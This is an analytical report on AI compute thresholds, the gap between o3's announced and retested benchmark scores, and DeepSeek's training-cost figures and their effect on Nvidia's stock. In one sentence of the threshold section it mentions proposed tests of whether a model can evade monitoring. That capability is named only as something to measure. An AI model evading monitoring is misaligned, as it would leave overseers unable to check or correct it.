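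The filter argument deals well with harmless models above the threshold, because an evaluation can clear them. It deals less well with dangerous models below the threshold, because only some other trigger could prompt anyone to evaluate them.

Updating the threshold is also awkward, because there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the list manageable, but efficient reasoning models would be more likely to fall below it.

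### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Kaplan's post greatly strengthened the case against relying on a threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. 机器之心 adds that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, remarked that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

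Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, so leaving it out does not explain the low totals. Kaplan attributes them to algorithmic progress, which has been so fast that it has dominated the growth in capabilities. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations for a single run. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it, but much of that use isn't counted in the total for one model.

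One outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, responded in the LessWrong thread by revising an earlier guess that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or the work of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nesov now thought 25,000 chips more likely. Such estimates rest on assumptions about model size, number format and how efficiently the chips run, so several modest errors can combine into a large one. Nesov also stressed that Anthropic had said "most" models, and its largest, Mythos and Fable, might well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

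Nesov thinks compute limits can still be useful despite the disclosure. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and better methods have since made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to reproduce it, and more to match its successors. The relevant measure is the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, which falls as methods improve, so a fixed limit goes out of date even if it was well chosen at first.

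California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also set their thresholds at 10^26, so leading models could fall below them. Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25, according to 机器之心. This would cover more of the efficient models, but it would also produce the longer list that Epoch AI warned about.

Replacing compute with pretraining loss would not solve the problem either, because a limit based on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with capability scores from fully trained models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

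## o3: the December 2024 scores and the later retests

While commentators argued about a scaling wall, OpenAI was testing o1's successor. Its livestream of 20 December 2024 introduced o3 with these scores:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | about 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| ARC-AGI, low compute | 53.6% | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI, high compute | 53.6% | 87.5% |
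| AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 87.7% |

For FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI, the earlier score is the best any system had reached. For the other two, it is o1's score, which the programmer Simon Willison noted from OpenAI's slides during the stream.

o3 got one of 30 AIME questions wrong, which left almost no room to measure later models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects, had more room. The previous best score belonged to an Amazon coding agent, according to Epoch AI. The biggest surprise was FrontierMath, where the best score rose from one problem in 50 to one in four. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician and the benchmark's main developer, found this shocking and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His reaction appears in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*,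 an early 2025 essay by a European AI Office employee writing in a personal capacity.

### ARC-AGI at two prices

ARC Prize tested o3 at OpenAI's invitation on 100 "semi-private" puzzles. These are unpublished, but they could have leaked because earlier commercial models had been tested on them. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored 18% and GPT-4o 5% on the same puzzles. The previous best score, 53.6%, came from a system that an outside developer built specifically for the test. Two people who tried a comparable private set scored 97% and 98%.

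o3 ran at two compute settings, and Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, give the estimated costs. The low setting scored 75.7% for about $20 a task. The high setting used 172 times as much compute and scored 87.5% for about $3,460 a task, or $346,000 in total. ARC Prize had offered $600,000 for a score of 85%, but only to systems that ran on a single graphics chip for under 12 hours with no internet access, so o3 did not qualify.

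François Chollet, who created the test, called the result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". But he warned that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He inferred that the high cost came from searching through an enormous number of possible solutions.

Pfister and Jud used this inference to make a stronger objection. Anyone solving an ARC-AGI puzzle can check a proposed rule against the examples before answering, so trying huge numbers of rules eventually works. A robot learning to use a coffee machine can make far fewer attempts without consequences. They concluded that o3's score came from stored knowledge and computing power, not intelligence. Their objection is about what the score means, and it doesn't explain why earlier systems that also used search had done so much worse.

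Shortly before o3, Chollet and colleagues wrote that a score could no longer be attributed to an approach alone, only to an approach with a given compute budget. As an example, they cited a developer who had reached 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of programs per puzzle. They estimated that a similar method would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles.

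At $346,000, o3 looked far cheaper than the roughly $3 million that Chollet and colleagues had expected to pay for the same score with GPT-4o. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) then reported on 3 April that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the high setting to about $30,000 a task. At that rate, 100 tasks would also cost about $3 million. Both totals are rough, but they make the low-compute result more impressive than the high-compute one, because it still cost only about $175 a task if its cost rose in proportion.

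### What outsiders could not check

In December, only OpenAI, ARC Prize and selected safety testers could use o3. Bengio added a late note about o3 to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and pointed out that there was no public information on how the model handled real-world work.

The FrontierMath score was the hardest to judge. OpenAI ran the test itself, with its own scaffold and without Epoch AI's involvement. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said during the livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of inference compute (quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report). Viewers could tell from this that compute mattered, but not how much OpenAI had used.

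OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. That funding became public only when OpenAI announced o3, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. Even then, Epoch AI did not say what access OpenAI had to the benchmark.

Epoch AI clarified OpenAI's role in FrontierMath in January 2025, after complaints from contributors and others. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 still in preparation. OpenAI would receive only the questions for that set.

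Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many didn't know. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open and promised to disclose funding and data access before people contributed to future projects. It also stressed that it was free to test any model on the problems and publish the results.

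With this access, OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers, or tested successive versions on the problems and kept whatever raised the score. Epoch AI's account contains no evidence that OpenAI did either. The 50 problems with hidden solutions could have helped settle the matter, but they weren't ready when o3 was scored. OpenAI's competitors had no such access, so comparing their scores with o3's was not entirely fair.

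### The retests of April 2025

*OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath results on 18 April 2025, two days after o3's public release. The released model scored about 10%.

Looking back at 2025, Epoch AI put o3's best score in its own tests at about 18.7%, up from 10% in April, without explaining the increase. One possible cause is a change it made in November 2025, when it allowed models ten times as many tokens per problem and reran some of the stronger ones. The 10% figure is correct for the April test, but it may understate what the released model could do with more tokens.

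On 22 April 2025, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* reported that the released o3 scored 41% on the original puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it failed to return an answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Even if it had answered all seven correctly, it would have scored 60%, below the preview's 75.7%.

At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, which would make the released model look almost as good as the preview. ARC Prize left this score off its leaderboard because the answers that came back quickly were more often correct, and the missing puzzles tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed.

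### Why the released model scored lower

The 15-point gap between the FrontierMath scores is too large to be due to chance. Sampling error is about two percentage points for a score of 10% on 290 problems and about three for a score of 25% on 180.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used the 180 problems available in November 2024, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. This difference could have only a limited effect on the score. Epoch AI's 10% corresponds to 29 correct answers out of 290. Even if the later set contained all 180 older problems and every correct answer fell among them, the score on the older problems would be only 29 out of 180, or 16%.

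Epoch AI's later figure of 18.7%, or about 54 correct answers, is easier to reconcile with a score of 25% on the older problems. Both could be true if o3 solved only about 8% of the 110 newer ones. The newer problems would then have to be much harder, which is possible but a large assumption.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. The released version could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had also made it cheaper to run and "more useful in general", according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

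OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview had also been trained on 75% of the original ARC-AGI dataset, while the released model had no direct training on it. ARC Prize publishes 800 of the 1,000 puzzles, 400 of them specifically for training, so the preview's training need not have included any test questions, though familiarity with the format probably helped.

A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model publicly available by early 2025. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at its high setting and with a Python tool, scored 32% on FrontierMath; Epoch AI got 11%. Glazer explained in a reply to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than it could for users. OpenAI may also have used an internal version of o3-mini, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable, but they suggest that test conditions mattered a great deal.

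OpenAI's statements about o3 support this explanation. In December, Chen had mentioned the heavy use of compute, and the company later told ARC Prize that the released model did not offer as much compute as the preview had used. On ARC-AGI, more compute had raised the preview's score by 12 points.

Later experiments show that extra inference compute can raise scores enough to explain much of the gap between o3's December result and Epoch AI's retest. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six newer models on a sample of 12 FrontierMath problems. Raising the token limit from one million to ten million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The same gain would raise o3's score from Epoch AI's 10% to about 22%.

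This is only a plausibility check, because one problem in a set of 12 changes the score by more than eight percentage points and the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models also stopped improving at smaller budgets than the others, so o3, which is even older, might have gained less.

A better set-up can also raise a model's score without any change to the model. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that changing how one small model was run, including how long it could reason, raised its score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, from 28% to 44%. That 16-point gain is about the size of the FrontierMath gap.

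More inference compute and a stronger scaffold are therefore the best-supported explanation for the FrontierMath gap, though the change of model contributed an unknown share. The ARC-AGI drop is harder to attribute because the two versions of o3 differed in both training and compute. The low April scores also count slightly against the suspicion that OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath answers, because a model that had memorised them should not need much compute to repeat them. The change of model weakens this evidence.

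### How long the correction took

Epoch AI's retest corrected the FrontierMath score 119 days after o3 was announced. The ARC-AGI correction came after 123 days. The revised cost of the high-compute run was public within 104 days, before outsiders could use the model.

Most of the delay came from a lack of access to o3. Once the public could use the model, Epoch AI published a result in two days and ARC Prize in six, so faster testing would have shortened the delay by almost nothing.

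Readers had reason to be cautious about the 25% score when it was announced. Chen stated the condition attached to it that day, and OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch AI later found, according to BusinessGhana. The 25% correctly described what OpenAI could achieve internally with a great deal of compute, but it was a mistake to treat it as the score of a product that people would soon be able to use.

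### Two starting points for 2025

The AI Digest survey, in which Binksmith and colleagues collected predictions about the end of 2025, used the high figure as a baseline. It originally listed 2% as the best FrontierMath score and added 24% after o3. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) put the leading score at about 10% at the start of the year and about 25% at the time of writing. The 10% figure matches Epoch AI's first retest of o3.

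By October, performance had more than doubled from the 10% baseline but had risen just one point from the 24% baseline set nearly ten months earlier. A reader using the 24% baseline could have concluded that AI had stopped getting better at mathematics.

By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. Progress over the year depends heavily on which starting score one chooses:

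| Starting score | Origin | Gain in points | End score ÷ start | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Best before o3 | 38.7 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 10% | Epoch AI's first o3 result | 30.7 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 18.7% | Epoch AI's highest o3 result | 22.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 24% | Survey baseline after o3 | 16.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The last column uses ln(score / (1 − score)), which reverses the sigmoid in the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On a single benchmark with a fixed slope, this quantity changes in proportion to capability. A starting score of 10% therefore implies more than twice as much improvement during 2025 as a starting score of 24%.

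The 24% score is the worst baseline for the year's progress, because using it means comparing OpenAI's test of its own model with Epoch AI's tests of later ones. The 10% score came from Epoch AI, like the later scores, but using it may exaggerate the gain because Epoch AI allowed more tokens from November 2025. If o3's 18.7% came from that larger allowance, it is the fairest baseline. The gain is then probably between 22 and 31 points.

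The 2% baseline instead measures how much the models available to the public improved. Chen had said in December that every model then available scored below 2%. Using this baseline assigns o3's whole improvement to 2025, when people could first use it, while using 24% assigns it to 2024. Either baseline is valid, but mixing them would count the same improvement twice or miss it.

SWE-bench Verified has the same problem on a smaller scale. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, which is 25.9 points above the pre-o3 figure of 55.0% but only 9.2 points above the 71.7% announced for o3.

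On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). o3's earlier scores can't be compared directly with results on the new version, so anyone making that comparison would need to run o3 again.

### The harder ARC test

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, a month before o3's release. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists the released o3 at 3.0% on 14 May, the same score as o3-mini. On the original puzzles, o3 had scored 53.0% and o3-mini 34.5%. The test's creators generally treat scores below 5% as noise, so at that point ARC-AGI-2 was too hard to show the clear difference between the models found on the original test.

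Scores on ARC-AGI-2 soon rose. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on a separate private set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, a system that produced many candidate answers and then judged between them scored 72.9% at $38.99 a task, the highest verified result at the time, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

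By November 2026, ARC Prize had scored Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, at 42.36% on the puzzles for $0.45 a task, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. The released o3 had solved almost none of them at its medium setting, at a cost of $2.52 a task.

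## DeepSeek's training cost: the figure, the misreading and the corrections

DeepSeek released V3 six days after OpenAI announced o3. Outsiders could download V3 and read a detailed account of its training immediately, while they had to wait almost four months to test o3. DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million and stated what that sum left out, but many readers still took it for the full price of building a leading AI model. A month later, the figure was part of the news behind the largest one-day loss of stock-market value by any company up to then.

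### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek gave the figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which measures the work in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour). The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the United States banned exports of its H100. An H800 computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
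|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek reported that pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, the full 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

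The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar work, which would put V3's training cost at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. The price assumption therefore affects the estimate much less than the decision about which costs to include.

DeepSeek wrote that the total covered "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3". It excluded salaries, earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a model to learn what it contributes. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, through a technique called distillation, and the table does not list the cost of training that model.

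### Checking the figure

On 27 January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that several experts considered DeepSeek's claims about cost and chips misleading or untrue. Epoch AI tested the cost claim by working out whether 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining could produce a model like V3.

V3 needs little computation for its size because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token passes through only 8 of them, plus one shared expert that every token uses. These sets of 256 hold about 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, so most parameters go unused for any one token. The usual rule of thumb counts only the parameters in use, so it gives an estimate of just 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pretraining.

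DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. Epoch AI assumed that an H800 could perform at most 1.5 × 10^15 such operations a second. At that speed, pretraining would have taken about 610,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million, so its chips ran at about 23% of that maximum.

The technology newsletter Stratechery used a higher maximum speed, about 1.9 × 10^15 operations a second, which would lower the utilisation to about 18%. Both results fall within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on H800s. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) instead used general scaling formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, also close to DeepSeek's figures.

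Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was why DeepSeek's training run had not been cheaper. It attributed this to the large amount of time that training a mixture-of-experts model spends on moving data. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between chips in almost every layer. Without countermeasures, delivering the tokens to their experts, just one of several transfers in each training step, could have taken about 11 days of network time.

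DeepSeek reduced the delay by overlapping data transfers with calculation and by favoring experts on nearby chips when routing tokens. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. Stratechery argued that this much effort made sense only on chips with slow connections, which supports DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s.

These checks show that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. Anyone can verify V3's size from the published model, but as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, nobody outside the company can verify how many tokens it was trained on. Still, for the true cost to be many times higher, DeepSeek would have to have trained on far more text than it reported or used its chips remarkably inefficiently. Epoch AI found no evidence that the company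 had understated the cost.

### What R1 added

R1 is V3 with further training, so its cost comes on top of V3's. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, using a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model wrote 16 answers to each question, usually in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. GRPO then compared each answer with the others in its group:

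advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

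If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs a base model that already answers correctly some of the time. Epoch AI thought most of the difficulty in making R1 was having a base model as good, cheap and fast as V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), GRPO training raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it on thousands of readable examples before another round of reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model further on about 800,000 samples and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

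The January 2025 version of the R1 paper gave no training cost, so Epoch AI estimated one. It multiplied 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, then by the computation each token required. The total was about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the computation used for V3's pretraining, and would have cost about $1 million if the chips were used as efficiently as in that pretraining. Epoch AI took the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work and named it as the biggest source of uncertainty.

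DeepSeek disclosed the cost on 17 September 2025, 240 days after R1's release, in a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000 at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the preliminary experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

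Epoch AI's estimate was about 3.4 times too high, which is quite good given so many unknowns, but two large errors had partly cancelled. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 answers per step, whereas DeepSeek used 512 (16 for each of 32 questions). It also assumed that reinforcement learning would use the chips about as efficiently as pretraining. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI supposed, the disclosed figures imply chip utilisation of only about 1% for R1-Zero. Longer answers would raise that to perhaps a few per cent.

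MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported a cost of the same order of magnitude. It ran the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model for three weeks on 512 H800s, the same number of chips DeepSeek had used. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists this stage at about 258,000 GPU-hours and $530,000. Both companies reported their own figures, but the similarity makes DeepSeek's $294,000 easier to believe.

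### One run and a whole company

Critics countered DeepSeek's training-cost figure with larger figures that measured different costs. On 31 January 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. They also put the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

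The estimates were based on a belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading, research, training and answering users. Running continuously, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours a year, of which V3's final training run would have used about 0.6%.

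Developing a model costs more than a single training run but less than a whole fleet of GPUs. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* suggested that V3's pretraining experiments had probably used two to four times the compute of the reported run. The newsletter's author had direct experience of such experimentation, having helped fine-tune about 1,000 models to find the recipe for one release.

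| Question | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to rent chips for V3's final run? | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at an assumed price |
| What did it cost to turn V3 into R1? | $0.3 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at the same price |
| What might V3's pretraining experiments have cost? | $11–22 million | Interconnects' estimate of compute, at the same price |
| What does it cost to run DeepSeek for a year? | Around $500 million | Interconnects' estimate |
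| What had DeepSeek spent on hardware? | Over $500 million | Patel and colleagues' estimate |
| What did all its servers cost to buy? | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues' estimate |

All these figures could be right at once. The first row is relevant to someone renting chips to repeat the V3 run with a known recipe, while the last three rows are relevant to someone who wants to found a company that could discover the recipe.

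Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure "wrong" and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the price of a whole product. This is fair criticism of the headlines, but DeepSeek had already stated the limitation. Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of the January paper because disclosing it would reveal how many chips the company had. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips and 147,000 GPU-hours. These figures do not support the suspicion, though they are self-reported.

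Evidence about how AI companies divide their research compute arrived in March 2026. Denain and Wu compared spending on the final training runs of released models with total spending on research and development compute:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

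The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the two Chinese companies published when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs, with wide margins of error. The rest of the money went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Without its video models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending would fall to about 12%.

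If final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's spending on research compute, the $5.9 million for the V3 and R1 runs would imply a total of $26 million to $61 million. This estimate is rough because the shares cover a year of releases rather than one model. It suggests that Interconnects' multiple of two to four was, if anything, too low. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs.

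### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Even for a single training run, $5.6 million looked very low. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put it at a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which implies that each of those cost about $280 million. A better-documented comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another downloadable model, released in July 2024. Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train it, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used, and it performed no better than DeepSeek's model, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

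Some saving was to be expected, because algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given level of capability every year. Ho and colleagues estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the saving over the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and V3 would be 6^(5/12), or about 2.1 times. Their estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no progress to fiftyfold a year, but even the fastest rate gives only a fivefold saving in five months. An elevenfold saving would require progress of about 300-fold a year.

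One design difference accounts for almost the entire gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which made V3 look far off trend. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. That is 10.9 times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses per token, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text.

DeepSeek had also adopted its version of the mixture of experts and multi-head latent attention before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Both were in its V2 model, from May 2024. Multi-head latent attention compresses the working memory a model uses while it processes and generates text. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93%, which mainly makes answers cheaper to produce. V3 then added 8-bit training at very large scale, a better way to spread work among the experts, and training to predict more than one token ahead. Much of the saving over Llama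 therefore didn't come from progress during those five months.

Comparing V3 with other models gives different results. Epoch AI chose Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model from April 2024, which took about twice V3's compute and performed significantly worse. Amodei chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered 7 to 10 months older than V3 and which cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between a ninth and a quarter as much.

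| Comparison model | V3's saving | Saving predicted at sixfold a year | How V3 compared in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 times fewer GPU-hours | 2.1 times | Equal or better |
| Llama 3 70B | About 2 times less compute | 3.3 times | Much better |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Roughly 4 to 9 times lower cost | 2.8 to 4.5 times | Worse, according to Amodei |

The comparison with Llama 3 70B is hard to interpret, because V3 saved less compute than the trend predicted but was also a much better model than Llama. Resolving this would require knowing how much compute Meta would have needed to match V3 with its own methods.

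Amodei used a slower trend, about fourfold a year, and argued that a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then cost three or four times less. He thought V3's lower quality was worth another factor of two, so a model like it could cost about eight times less than Sonnet and still be on trend. Doubling the saving predicted by the sixfold-a-year trend in the same way gives about 6 to 9 times, which overlaps with the estimated 4 to 9. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost or the internal tests behind the factor of two. But Epoch AI, which had no competing model, also guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency.

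Two later models show how much GPU-hours depend on design. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in 2025, took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours and uses only about 5 billion parameters per token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that Apertus 70B, a dense model from the same year, took about 6 million GPU-hours on the newer H200. Someone who compared only GPU-hours would conclude that gpt-oss was an advance on V3 and that Apertus was a regression.

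V3 therefore cost far less to train than Llama 3.1 405B, but compared with the most efficient American models, its cost was probably close to the trend. Comparing V3 with Sonnet is the better test of whether progress had sped up, because both are efficient designs. Comparing it with Llama was much easier, because Meta had published its GPU-hours and the makers of the leading closed models had not.

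### How a month-old figure reached the stock market

Everything needed to interpret the V3 figure correctly was public before R1 appeared. The wider reaction came in stages:

- **26 December 2024:** DeepSeek published the V3 report, including the list of costs it had left out.
- **Before 20 January 2025:** Interconnects warned that the figure for the last training run should not be the basis for judging what frontier models cost.
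- **20 January:** DeepSeek released R1. VentureBeat, TechCrunch and a few other outlets covered it, according to Surface Area's *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, but Nvidia's shares did not move.
- **21 January:** Stratechery wrote about R1 and mentioned its low cost.
- **22 January:** Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcaster, asked publicly whether investors should value AI companies and their suppliers differently if DeepSeek's claims were true.
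- **27 January:** Nvidia's shares fell 17%.

Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value that Monday, the largest loss in stock-market history, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and, in its subheading, credited DeepSeek with the same performance for "11 times less hardware cost". Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, whose data-centre businesses depend on Nvidia's chips, each lost at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW. The fall came 32 days after the V3 report and a week after R1.

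Press coverage often compared the cost of one training run with sums of a different kind. The Christian Science Monitor's *China's DeepSeek impresses. But is a 'fast follow' good enough in AI?* (2025) contrasted $5.6 million with "the West's billions". The New York Sun's *China's Bargain-Basement DeepSeek Deep Sixes Artificial Intelligence Stocks on Wall Street* mentioned the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned to invest in American infrastructure over four years. But the newspaper also called the $6 million figure misleading and quoted DeepSeek's statement that it excluded earlier research, so at least one general publication explained the figure correctly during the sell-off.

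Stratechery published an explanation on the day of the fall. It quoted the exclusion in full, showed that the figure was plausible for a final run, and concluded that nobody could replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million. Amodei said the same week that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Around the end of January, Epoch AI published its check of V3 and its estimate for R1, and Patel and colleagues published their totals for the whole company. S&P Global, a financial-data firm, also noted that DeepSeek's figure covered only the final run.

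DeepSeek published the correct interpretation of V3's cost together with the figure, so the correction lag was, strictly speaking, zero. The only delay was the time that interpretation took to spread.

Some people made the opposite mistake and treated DeepSeek's total stock of chips as proof that it had lied about one run. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of export controls. Even if he was right, DeepSeek could have owned 50,000 chips and used only 2,048 of them for V3.

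The claim had also changed as people repeated it. Stratechery guessed that Wang had relied on a November 2024 post by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, which mentioned "over 50k Hopper GPUs", a category that includes the H800s DeepSeek could buy legally. Amodei had repeated the H100 version in interviews and corrected it in a footnote to his essay. The 50,000 figure that three prominent people cited may therefore have come from a single SemiAnalysis estimate.

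### Why the correction did not reach investors

DeepSeek released V3 on the day after Christmas, when much of the Western AI world was on holiday. Few investors had heard of the company, and Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek* that even China's AI community had rarely mentioned it before December 2024. V3 was a cheap but ordinary model, and it interested mainly specialists. R1 then matched OpenAI's celebrated o1, and DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, so V3's cost figure now seemed to describe something much more important.

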